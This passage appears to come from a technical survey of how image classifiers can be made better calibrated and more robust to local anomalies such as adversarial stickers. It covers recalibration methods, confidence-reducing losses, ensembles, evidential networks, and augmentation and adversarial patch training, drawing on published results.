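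Either kind of map shows where the network found evidence, but not which feature it used there. A bright patch over a watermark could mean that the network responds to the characters, their colour or any pattern of thin strokes. Li and colleagues began with maps that highlighted the watermark on carton pictures, then stamped a watermark with different wording on pictures of everything else. The probability of "carton" still went up, which suggests that the network was responding to the presence of a watermark rather than its wording.

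## Correcting confidence with losses, recalibration and ensembles

When a test reveals confident mistakes, the easiest remedy is to adjust the network's probabilities without changing the network itself. A designer can also train with a different loss or average the predictions of several networks. Studies of these methods mostly measure calibration on familiar images or under dataset shift, and seldom include images with stickers or hidden regions. But the methods are simple enough that much of their effect on the banana examples can be worked out from their formulas.

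### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before softmax. A T above 1 brings the logits closer together and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 raises it. To find T, the designer keeps the trained network's weights fixed, runs the network on labelled images kept out of training, stores the logits, and searches for the T that gives the lowest log loss.

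Suppose a two-class network assigns log-odds of 4, or 98.2% confidence, to its predicted class on each of 1,000 held-out photographs, and gets 900 of them right. Log loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy of 90%, which corresponds to log-odds of log 9, or about 2.2. The temperature divides the log-odds, so its best value is 4 / 2.2, or about 1.82. A real network's confidence varies between photographs, so one temperature can match confidence to accuracy only overall, but a single parameter is hard to overfit.

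Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so it can't correct a wrong label. In the earlier example with 49 regions, a sticker brought the log-odds of banana to −5.4. At a temperature of 2 they become −2.7, and the classifier still labels the image "toaster" with 94% confidence. The table also includes two photographs without a sticker, both classified correctly. In one, all 49 regions support banana, and the log-odds are 9.8. In the other, something hides 22 regions, which contribute nothing, so the log-odds are 5.4.

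| Temperature | Whole banana, labelled banana | Partly hidden banana, labelled banana | Stickered banana, labelled toaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 99.998% | 99.998% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.55% | 99.55% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

If predictions with less than 80% confidence are referred to a person, a temperature of 4 would lead to review of the stickered photograph, but also of the partly hidden banana, which the classifier had right. No temperature can separate the two, because their log-odds differ only in sign, so their confidence is equal at every temperature.

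### Fitting a curve instead of a number

Isotonic regression replaces the single temperature with a curve that maps confidence to accuracy and is constrained only to never decrease. It sorts the held-out predictions by confidence, assigns 1 to each correct one and 0 to each wrong one, and averages neighbouring values wherever a higher confidence has a lower value.

Of the ten invented predictions in the discussion of ECE, only those at 0.55 and 0.97 were wrong. Sorted by confidence, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the values are a 0, seven 1s, a 0 and a 1. Isotonic regression doesn't allow the curve to fall, so it averages the 0 at 0.97 with the seven 1s before it to get 7/8. The resulting curve gives 0% at a confidence of 0.55, 87.5% from 0.58 to 0.97, and 100% at 0.99. The 0% and 100% values each come from a single prediction, which shows why isotonic regression needs far more data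 than temperature scaling.

A more flexible recalibration curve doesn't help when a sticker fools the classifier. VGG16 was more confident in "toaster" for the stickered photograph than in "banana" for the plain one, and a curve that never falls cannot reverse that order. Spline calibration, which joins short cubic curves into a smooth one, also cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when they have the same confidence. Lowering only the wrong answers' confidence in that case requires information besides the confidence.

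### A temperature for each input

One source of such information is how unfamiliar the input looks. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tried the formula

T(x) = T₀ + T₁ × novelty(x),

where novelty(x) is a score between 0 and 1 from a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs. They chose T₀ and T₁ on held-out familiar images. Density-aware calibration, or DAC, gets its measure of novelty from inside the classifier. At several layers, it calculates how far the input's features are from those of the nearest training examples, and raises the temperature when the distances are large.

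Energy-based calibration uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The energy of an input is

F(z) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

It is strongly negative when at least one logit is high. As Roschewitz and colleagues describe the method, it fits one bell curve, P₁, to the energies of correctly classified held-out images and another, P₂, to the energies of misclassified images and images unrelated to the task. The temperature is then

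T(z) = T_ts − θ₁P₁(F(z)) + θ₂P₂(F(z)),

where T_ts is the ordinary temperature and the method fits θ₁ and θ₂ to minimise squared error. With positive θ₁ and θ₂, an input whose energy is typical of correct answers gets a lower temperature and more confidence.

Energy can identify an input with low logits for every class. The logits −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, but their energy is +5.9 instead of −4.1. The sticker in the three-class banana example raises the toaster logit to 8, which lowers the energy to −8.0. If correct answers tend to have strongly negative energies, as one would expect, the method may score the stickered photograph as especially familiar.

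Distances between features might work better, depending on the features. A patch designed to be classified as a toaster may push the picture's features towards those of real toasters, so the distance to the nearest training examples would be small. Even a perfect novelty score would only lower the confidence. In the two-class example, a temperature of about 13 reduces "toaster" from 99.55% to 60%, but the label is still wrong.

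### Clipping unusually large features

Feature clipping replaces every feature value above a ceiling with the ceiling, just before the final layer. The designer can choose the ceiling on held-out images, as with a temperature, without retraining the network. Clipping changes some features more than others, so unlike temperature scaling it can change the predicted label, which may raise or lower accuracy.

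Clipping limits the effect of a local anomaly much more when it is applied at each position before averaging than when it is applied to the average. For example, a feature that raises the toaster logit might have a value of 1 at each of 49 positions in an ordinary photograph. If a sticker raises the value to 148 at one position, the average over positions rises from 1 to 4. A ceiling of 2 applied after averaging reduces the 4 to 2, which is still double the usual value. If the same ceiling is applied at each position before averaging, the 148 becomes 2 and the average is 50/49, or about 1.02.

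Clipping before averaging is much closer to the cap on regional evidence described earlier, and it addresses the extreme local scores that Xiang and colleagues measured in PatchGuard. Clipping doesn't stop a network with wide receptive fields from spreading the sticker's influence over all 49 positions. An attacker who knows the ceiling can also raise many features to just below it. A ceiling chosen for low log loss on clean images is tuned to ordinary overconfidence and may be far too high to limit a patch's effect.

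### Losses that discourage high confidence

Standard training minimises log loss (cross-entropy), which keeps rewarding a network for raising its confidence from 99% to 99.9% on examples it already gets right. Three popular changes to the loss weaken that reward.

Label smoothing changes the targets. If y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, C is the number of classes and λ sets the amount of smoothing, the new target is

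ỹ = (1 − λ)y + λ/C.

With two classes and λ = 0.05, label smoothing sets the target for the true class to 97.5%, so the log-odds that minimize the loss on a training example are log(0.975 / 0.025), or about 3.7. With 1,000 classes, the optimal gap between the true class's logit and each of the others is about 9.9, because the same 5% is divided among many more classes.

Entropy regularisation keeps the ordinary targets and subtracts a reward for spreading the probability:

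loss = −log p_true − αH(p),

where H(p) is the predictive entropy and α sets the strength of the reward. With two classes and α = 0.1, the best log-odds on a training example are about 10, or 99.995%, so on its own this is the gentler restraint. Together with label smoothing at λ = 0.05, it lowers the best confidence from 97.5% to 96.3%.

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well:

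loss = −(1 − p_true)^γ × log p_true.

With γ = 3, an example whose true class gets 90% probability contributes a thousandth of its ordinary log loss, and one whose true class gets 50% contributes an eighth. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a version that raises γ to 5 when the true class gets less than 20%.

All three formulas depend only on the probabilities for the whole picture, so they treat a confidence of 97% the same whether it came from 40 regions or from one. They also restrain confidence only on the training examples and do not limit the logits of a photograph with a sticker that never appeared in training.

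### What 420 models showed about dataset shift

In an unusually broad comparison, Roschewitz and colleagues tested these losses and corrections on eight tasks, each with a familiar test set and at least one shifted set.

| Task | Classes | What changed in the shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| Living things (Living17) | 17 | Subgroups of each class |
| Assorted objects and animals (Entity30) | 30 | Subgroups of each class |
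| Cancer in tissue slides (CameLyon) | 2 | Staining, at other hospitals |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, population, share of each class |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 5 | Scanner, population, share of each class |
| Breast density in mammograms (EMBED) | 4 | Scanner |
| Wildlife camera pictures | 182 | Location, share of each class |
| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs replaced by sketches, paintings and clip art |

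For each task they used five losses: ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. With each loss they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained foundation models, or five for the medical tasks, for a total of 420 models. They kept λ at 0.05 and α at 0.1 throughout, because a designer doesn't yet have the shifted data needed to tune these settings for it.

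Without recalibration, the combined loss was the best choice under shift. Among the models trained from scratch, it gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither label smoothing nor entropy regularisation alone was as consistent. After recalibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, so a designer who plans to recalibrate has little reason to change the loss.

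The choice of recalibration method also mattered less than the images used to fit it. Roschewitz and colleagues added images from Textures, a collection of photographs of surface patterns, to the calibration set and assigned equal probability to every class for each added image. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even those with X-rays and tissue slides, which look nothing like the added images. Plain temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data and already requires such images. Once every method used these images, the differences between methods were no longer statistically significant.

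The invented example with 1,000 photographs suggests why the added images work. Suppose the designer adds 100 unrelated images, also with log-odds of 4, and sets their targets to 50% for each class. The best overall confidence is then (900 + 50) / 1,100, or 86%, and the temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.17. Confidence is now four points too low on familiar photographs but about right on a shifted set where accuracy has fallen to 86%. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five tasks, and on most of them, adding unrelated images equal to about 10% of the ordinary calibration set gave a good compromise.

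More elaborate methods brought uneven gains. Adding DAC helped substantially on the mammograms, worsened calibration under shift for some methods on the tissue slides, and had little effect on many of the other tasks. Combining a form of temperature scaling with isotonic regression that fits a separate curve for each class could change the predicted label and tended to lower accuracy.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under distribution shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of which correction was applied afterward. Model size does not explain this advantage, because a ViT-Base that started from DINOv2's weights was better calibrated than the same architecture trained from scratch, and calibration otherwise tended to worsen as models grew. Temperature scaling with unrelated images still improved the fine-tuned models' calibration.

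A new scanner or stain alters the whole picture, and a sketch differs from a photograph almost everywhere, so these results are not evidence about local anomalies. Such widespread changes tend to lower accuracy on many inputs, and a general reduction in confidence is a sensible response. A sticker, however, affects a few inputs drastically. In the two-class example, raising the temperature from 1.82 to 2.17 lowers the confidence in "toaster" only from 95% to 92%. The study supports adding unrelated images to protect against dataset shift, but a designer who expects stickers also needs another method.

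### When the network is underconfident

The usual advice on recalibration assumes an overconfident network, an assumption that Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues challenged in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the most recent image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. As described earlier, Hekler and colleagues found that newer models, in this case ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on familiar images. Results may differ for other kinds of data. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that five foundation models for time series, such as sales or temperature records, tended to be neither overconfident nor underconfident.

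For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1 and recalibration raises confidence. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016, and that of the older Vision Transformer from 0.038 to 0.021. Isotonic regression and splines did better still on ImageNet. On four sets of medical images, where there was often much less data to fit a curve, temperature scaling and a variant of it were the most reliable. (The variant mixes the corrected probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes.)

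The correction can worsen calibration under dataset shift, because the model's original, lower confidence was useful there. On photographs with severe corruptions such as blur or noise, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. Recalibration still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, but worsened its calibration on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet-50.

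This is consistent with the benefit that Roschewitz and colleagues found, because Hekler and colleagues fitted their corrections only to familiar images. Including unrelated images in the calibration set would have pushed the temperature back up, although nobody has shown that this would be enough for EVA.

A temperature below 1 is a particular concern with stickers. If a classifier gives its answers log-odds of 1 and is right 90% of the time, the best temperature is 0.46. This correctly raises ordinary confidence from 73% to 90%, but it also raises confidence in "toaster" on the stickered photograph from 99.55% to 99.999%. After recalibrating an underconfident network, a designer should therefore repeat the sticker tests and set the threshold for human review using the recalibrated confidences.

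Hekler and colleagues mention architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the newer models' underconfidence, but did not establish which were responsible. Pretraining on a large collection can't be the whole explanation, since their Vision Transformer was also pretrained on one. The pattern under shift disappeared when they retrained the models on skin photographs, where calibration error again rose as accuracy fell. Some of the corruptions they applied to these photographs were local, such as black corners and written characters, but they report only averages over all 15 types, so the effect of the written characters alone is unknown.

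### Networks that measure distance

An ordinary ReLU network can grow more confident as an input moves away from the training data. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) changes the network itself to prevent this. It limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and connections that carry the input past each layer help keep different inputs from getting nearly the same features. Inputs that are far apart should then have features that are far apart. SNGP also replaces the usual final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data.

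The final layer gives every logit z a variance v, which is small near the training examples and large far from them. A common way to combine the two is

adjusted logit = z / √(1 + πv/8).

If the variance is the same for all classes, this is equivalent to using a separate temperature for each input. In the two-class example, a variance of about 36 would reduce the confidence in "toaster" from 99.55% to 80% without changing the label.

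It is uncertain whether a sticker produces a large variance. A 32-pixel square leaves 98% of the picture unchanged, so the stickered photograph may be closer to the original than another ordinary photograph of a banana would be. The limit on stretching could help by reducing the sticker's effect on the logits, but it could also keep the features close to those of familiar images, which would keep the variance small. Accidental anomalies in training photographs are a further difficulty, because a copyright tag that appears in hundreds of horse photographs is already familiar.

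*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared many scores for detecting mistakes and unfamiliar images. A score's performance depended largely on the features the network had learned. Scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features did better in convolutional networks, while other kinds remained competitive in a vision transformer. The unfamiliar inputs were whole images from other collections, such as house numbers and textures, so the ranking may not hold for a familiar scene with one strange object in it.

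### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to report in a single pass how much evidence it has. As *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains, its outputs are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. In a common version, the network gives every class k an amount of evidence e_k that cannot be negative. With K classes,

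α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S.

Here p_k is the probability of class k, and u is the uncertainty due to lack of evidence. With three classes and no evidence, each class has probability 1/3 and u is 1. The table adds three invented cases.

| Evidence for banana, toaster, mug | Highest probability | u |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, all classes tied | 1 |
| 40, 2, 0 | Banana, 91% | 0.067 |
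| 40, 40, 0 | 49%, banana and toaster tied | 0.036 |
| 40, 402, 0 | Toaster, 91% | 0.007 |

The design can distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, which softmax cannot do. In the bottom row, a sticker adds 400 to the evidence for toaster. The answer is wrong, but u is lower than for the plain photograph in the second row because u depends only on the total evidence. Preventing this would require a limit on the evidence from any one region, which the evidential formula does not include.

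A more basic objection is that the training labels alone can't determine how much total evidence the network should report. Parameters of 9 and 1 for two classes predict 90% and 10%, and so do parameters of 900 and 100, but u is 0.2 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. Each training photograph has a single label, which is equally probable under both. The total therefore depends on the loss and on the penalties the designer adds to it. A designer who wants u to mean lack of knowledge has to check separately that it falls as training data accumulates and rises on inputs unlike that data. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites critical papers on whether these methods represent missing knowledge faithfully, whether they remain reliable under attack, and whether their abilities are "a mirage".

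### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty more directly, by training the same network several times from different random starting weights and averaging the predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on images from classes absent from the training data. On the images that looked least like the digits, the networks' predictions differed widely and the average confidence was low.

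Li and Hoiem tested ensembles of ten networks on unfamiliar images that still belonged to one of the classes, such as a dog of a breed missing from training. One of their single networks was 12 times as likely to be wrong at 99% confidence when the person photographed was from an unfamiliar age group. Temperature scaling was the best of the fast remedies, and averaging calibrated networks was the best overall. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times the computing power of one network, so they also trained single networks to imitate the ensemble's probabilities.

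Evidence on whether averaging models' predictions improves calibration had been mixed, so Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three models drawn at random from those they had trained. Ensembling improved calibration under shift whichever correction they used. Temperature scaling worked better under shift when they applied it to each member before averaging, but on familiar images from five of the tasks it worked better when they applied it to the average.

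Averaging lowers confidence whenever the members disagree, which probably explains the difference. If each member is right 90% of the time and 90% confident, the ensemble's average confidence can't exceed 90%, while its accuracy is usually higher. The ensemble is then underconfident on familiar images, so its accuracy can fall somewhat under shift before it becomes overconfident. A correction after averaging removes that margin. The same reasoning could also explain why unrelated images in the calibration set often made ensembles worse, since they lower confidence that averaging has already lowered. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, calibrated with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging, gave the best results in the study.

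Adding more members to an ensemble soon brings little benefit on clean images. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), an ensemble of three ResNet-50s had an accuracy of 77.2% and a Brier score of 0.321 on ImageNet, while an ensemble of ten had 77.8% and 0.314.

### Whether the members disagree about a patch

An ensemble can detect a sticker only if some members resist it or make different mistakes. Suppose the sticker in the three-class example fools two of three networks, which give "toaster" a probability of 98.2%, while the third gives it only 4.7%. The average is 67%, which is below a threshold of 80%, so the photograph goes to a person. If all three are fooled in the same way, the average is 98.2% and mutual information is zero. Adding members doesn't necessarily help. If only one network out of ten resists the sticker, the average for "toaster"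 is 89%, which is above the threshold.

Members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a training set, so they are likely to share weaknesses. Patches transfer even between different architectures. *BB-Patch* (2024) describes a patch fitted to a ResNet-50 that reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 34.2% on VGG16 and from 68.2% to 34.2% on MobileNet. The results include no neutral patch for comparison, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the patch covering the object. They also do not show whether the networks chose the same wrong label.

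The ready-made patches described earlier suggest that they often would not. In most images, the patches led SqueezeNet, one of the networks used to make them, to predict the intended class. They rarely did so for GoogLeNet or MobileNet, although accuracy fell for all three. Networks that the attacker did not plan for may therefore make different errors, and their disagreement could reveal the patch.

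An attacker who knows about the ensemble can remove most of that protection. Pintor and colleagues fitted a patch to several networks at once, and the same method works on the members of an ensemble. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that, even if attacks on one member fail against the others, an ensemble can't be secure against an attacker with full knowledge unless its members are robust to direct attacks. The argument concerns small changes to the whole image but applies equally well to patches.

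Attackers can also change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* made the area under the risk–coverage curve of ResNet-50 ensembles about eight times worse with tiny changes to every pixel. Larger ensembles resisted the attack better than smaller ones, and even the smallest resisted it better than a single network.

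The closest evidence on disagreement over a small local detail comes from *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025). They grouped handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and gave some training images a colour that revealed the class. The colour covered the whole image in one version and only a single pixel in the top left corner in the other. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on images without the colour. The table gives the accuracy after 25 passes through the training data.

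| Share of training images with the cue | Colour over the whole image | One coloured pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

A single pixel lowered the ensemble's accuracy by about 30 points, although the figures for the pixel come from three runs, with standard errors of up to 11 points. Wimmer and colleagues also measured disagreement among the ensemble's three networks on images of the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes. After training with a strong colour cue over the whole image, the networks often predicted three different classes, each with nearly full confidence, so mutual information was close to its maximum. The single pixel had a similar but weaker effect, and when every training image had the pixel, disagreement began to fall later in training. These results cover only the least confident fifth of predictions,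 and disagreement was generally lower on digits that did belong to the classes.

The coloured pixel was absent from all these test images. The networks had learned to depend on it, and without it their predictions differed. A watermark that points to the wrong class is the opposite case, because the feature is present and every member has learned to associate it with the same class. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that networks may agree because they use the same shortcut. Their result still supports a test for such dependence. If covering a small detail makes the members of an ensemble disagree much more than covering a similar area elsewhere, they probably depend on that detail.

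Some researchers train ensemble members to disagree. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) adds a loss term that rewards diverse predictions, and reports that this helps against shortcut learning and improves uncertainty estimates. If one network relies on the watermark and another on the object, their predictions will differ when the two conflict. But rewarding disagreement doesn't identify which network relies on the better feature. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) found that the average accuracy of an ensemble fell as its diversity rose, unless a further step selected the better members.

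Chua, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)*, trained a Bayesian network, in which some weights are probability distributions instead of fixed values, to find the patch in a patched image and report how sure it is of the location. They report better results than the methods they compared it with. However, their network had to learn what patches look like, and its success does not show that an ordinary ensemble would disagree about the class of a patched image.

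A designer relying on disagreement between ensemble members should therefore measure it on the anomalies expected in use. The tests described earlier are enough if the tester records each member's label and confidence separately and counts how often all the members choose the same wrong class with confidence above the threshold for human review. If an attack is plausible, the tests must include a patch designed to fool all the members together.

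## Training methods that reduce reliance on single regions

Most of the corrections described so far lower confidence in a wrong label without changing the label. Training can change the label itself by making a network use more of each picture. Hiding or replacing parts of the training pictures requires the least computation, adding almost none to ordinary training. Adversarial training requires far more because it searches for a harmful patch for each picture it attacks. Retraining only the last layer also takes little computation, but someone has to know which stray feature to remove.

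### Hiding part of the picture

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, blanked out a random square of each training picture and left the label unchanged. For CIFAR-10, they used 16×16-pixel squares on 32×32-pixel pictures. They chose the square's centre at random and let the square extend past the picture's edge, so on average it hid about 19% of the picture instead of 25%. Letting it cross the edge was critical for accuracy, and they suggest this is because a network also needs to see some pictures that are mostly visible. They had first tried covering the parts that produced the strongest features, such as heads and wheels, but a random square worked just as well.

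Cutout reduced the error of a wide ResNet from 3.9% to 3.1% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the best square was only 8 pixels on a side and the gain was smaller, from 18.8% to 18.4%. DeVries and Taylor attribute this to small details mattering more when the classes are similar, as with maple and oak trees. Squares that were too large made accuracy worse than training without Cutout. Hiding large regions is therefore risky when classes differ in one small detail, such as a lesion.

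*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong et al., 2017) varied the size and shape of the hidden region. In half of the training pictures, a random rectangle covering 2% to 40% of the area was filled with random pixel values. Error on CIFAR-10 fell by a similar amount, from 3.8% to 3.1%. Scattering random values over single pixels instead of a block did not improve accuracy, probably because the neighbours of a lost pixel carry nearly the same information. When parts of the test pictures were covered, the network trained with random erasing did much better than one trained without it. This is evidence that random erasing protects against hidden regions, which it imitates in training.

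Both methods keep the full label no matter how much of the image they hide. If the square covers the whole banana, the target is still 100% banana, so the network learns to give high confidence on little evidence, and perhaps to recognise the kitchen in the background instead of the banana.

### Mixing labels by area

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, filled the hidden rectangle with the same region of another training picture and divided the label between the two classes by area. If a piece of a cat photograph covers 40% of a dog photograph, the target is 60% dog and 40% cat. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) writes the loss in terms of regions. If s of a picture's P regions come from the second photograph,

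loss = (1 − s/P) × loss for the first label + (s/P) × loss for the second label.

If CutMix pastes one region of a toaster photograph into a banana photograph, using the earlier 7-by-7 grid, the target for banana is 48/49, or 98%. The log-odds that minimise the loss are log 48, or about 3.9, whereas a sticker in a single region pushed the total down to −5.4 in the earlier example. CutMix therefore rewards a network for counting a region roughly in proportion to its area, which has much the same effect as a cap.

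However, CutMix training images rarely contain anything like an attacker's sticker. The pasted piece is equally likely to cover any fraction of the image, so it covers 2% or less in only about one in 50 of these images. The pieces also come from ordinary photographs, whereas an attacker chooses a pattern that produces extreme features.

CutMix divides the label between the two classes according to the image area each occupies, but area is only a rough measure of evidence. If the pasted rectangle contains only the background from a photo of a toaster, "toaster" still gets its share of the label. Even so, proportional labels worked better than the alternatives Yun and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-100, the error was 14.5% with proportional labels, 15.2% when each class always got half, 15.9% when the larger piece got the whole label, and 16.5% without CutMix.

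The table compares CutMix with Cutout and with Mixup, which blends two whole images. The first two columns give results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column shows how well the confidence of a different network, trained on CIFAR-100, separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack | AUROC, familiar against unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
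| Ordinary | 76.3% | 8.2% | 0.87 |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 24.4% | 0.49 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 31.0% | 0.94 |

The attack changes every pixel slightly in a single step, so it is weak evidence about patches, and an attack with more steps would probably cause more errors. Tests that hide part of the image are more relevant. Cutout and CutMix both reduced errors considerably when Yun and colleagues blacked out the centre of each picture, or everything except the centre. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although it had never used black squares in training. Some evidence also suggests that CutMix makes a network use more of the object. When Yun and colleagues used a ResNet-50's activation maps to draw boxes around birds, CutMix raised the share of correct boxes from 49.4% to 54.8%. On ImageNet, it raised the share by only one percentage point.

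The last column shows that Cutout made confidence a worse guide to whether a picture was familiar, although it raised accuracy. Yun and colleagues take CutMix's better AUROC as evidence that it corrects overconfidence. But AUROC does not measure calibration, and the unfamiliar inputs were whole images or noise, not familiar images with local anomalies.

CutMix may even make a network underconfident on ordinary pictures. The larger of the two labels in a mixture averages 75%, so training mainly on mixtures does little to push a network towards 99% confidence. ConvNeXt, which Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident, is trained with CutMix, Mixup, random erasing and label smoothing. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show which of the four methods caused the underconfidence.

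### Penalising confidence in a scrambled picture

Unlike the methods above, the one in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) penalises a network for ignoring how the parts of an object fit together. Qin, Zhang and colleagues scrambled training pictures until people could hardly recognise them, and taught a transformer not to recognise them either. They shuffled square tiles, rotated each tile by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or replaced the central tiles with tiles from the edge.

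Ordinary transformers can classify pictures surprisingly often even after their tiles are shuffled. One that classified 84.1% of normal ImageNet pictures correctly still got 57.8% right after Qin and colleagues shuffled tiles 32 pixels wide. Part of this accuracy came from the tiles lining up with the transformer's 16-pixel tokens. With 24-pixel tiles, which cut across the tokens, accuracy was 32.9%, still well above the 9.2% of a comparable convolutional network. The transformer often assigned high confidence to its answers on the shuffled pictures.

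To test whether the details that survive shuffling are reliable, Qin and colleagues trained a transformer only on shuffled images. It was 79.1% accurate on unshuffled images, about 5 points below the standard model. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic renderings of the same classes, it was 17 points below the standard model, a relative drop of nearly half. Local details were almost enough to classify familiar photographs but were much less useful for artistic renderings.

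Negative augmentation adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = log loss on normal pictures + λ × penalty on scrambled pictures.

The simplest penalty is the log loss against a target that gives every class the same probability. With three classes, predicting 98%, 1% and 1% for a scrambled picture gives a loss of 3.08, while equal probabilities give the minimum, 1.10. Another version rewards the network for giving the normal and scrambled pictures different probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues used the same equal-probability target for unrelated images, but only to fit a temperature. Here, training with the penalty changes the network's weights, and the scrambled pictures contain the object's parts in the wrong arrangement.

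Training with the penalty reduced accuracy on scrambled pictures almost to chance. Its effect on other pictures was small but mostly positive. Rotated tiles with the equal-probability target raised the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet from 77.6% to 78.2% on normal pictures, from 50.8% to 52.4% on corrupted ones and from 20.3% to 21.4% on artistic renderings. When Qin and colleagues first pretrained the model on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger than ImageNet, shuffled tiles with the other penalty added about one point on corrupted pictures and on renderings. They call the improvement consistent, although one of their combinations reduced accuracy on renderings by 0.4 points.

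These gains concern dataset shift, and scrambled pictures do not resemble a photograph with a sticker, in which 98% of the arrangement is intact. The method trains the network to lower its confidence when the arrangement is wrong, so it is better suited to images such as five loose wheels, which BagNet would classify as a bicycle. Whether the network's confidence then matches its accuracy on partly hidden objects needs a separate test.

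### Training against patches

Adversarial training confronts the network with patches designed to fool it at that moment. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, state the aim as

min over w of { average of [max over m, δ of L(f((1 − m)x + mδ; w), y)] + average of L(f(x; w), y) }.

Here f is the network, w is its weights, x is an image, y is its label, and L is the log loss. The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and δ holds the patch's pixels. The inner maximization represents an attacker searching for the most damaging patch and position. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. The second average keeps normal images in the training, and each batch was half normal and half patched.

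The search starts with a random square patch in a random place. At each step it changes every pixel of the patch in the direction that raises the loss. It then tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right, and keeps the best move if it raises the loss further. Trying all four directions takes five passes through the network instead of one. A faster version tries one random direction and takes two passes.

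Rao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of German traffic signs. The patch was 8 by 8 pixels, or 6% of the picture, and could not touch the central 10-by-10 region. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network misclassified, first without a patch and then with the worst patch found when the attacker could also move it. The attacker made 33 attempts on every picture.

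| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, patch | Signs, clean | Signs, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7% | 100% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Squares of random noise | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, one direction tried | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial, four directions tried | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

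The training method in the second row is similar to random erasing. Its results show that learning to ignore noise gives almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and little on traffic signs. The best adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy on either dataset. Rao and colleagues suggest that this is because patched pictures are different enough from normal ones for the network to learn both. The adversarially trained network in PatchMap did lose clean accuracy, but its training used small changes to every pixel.

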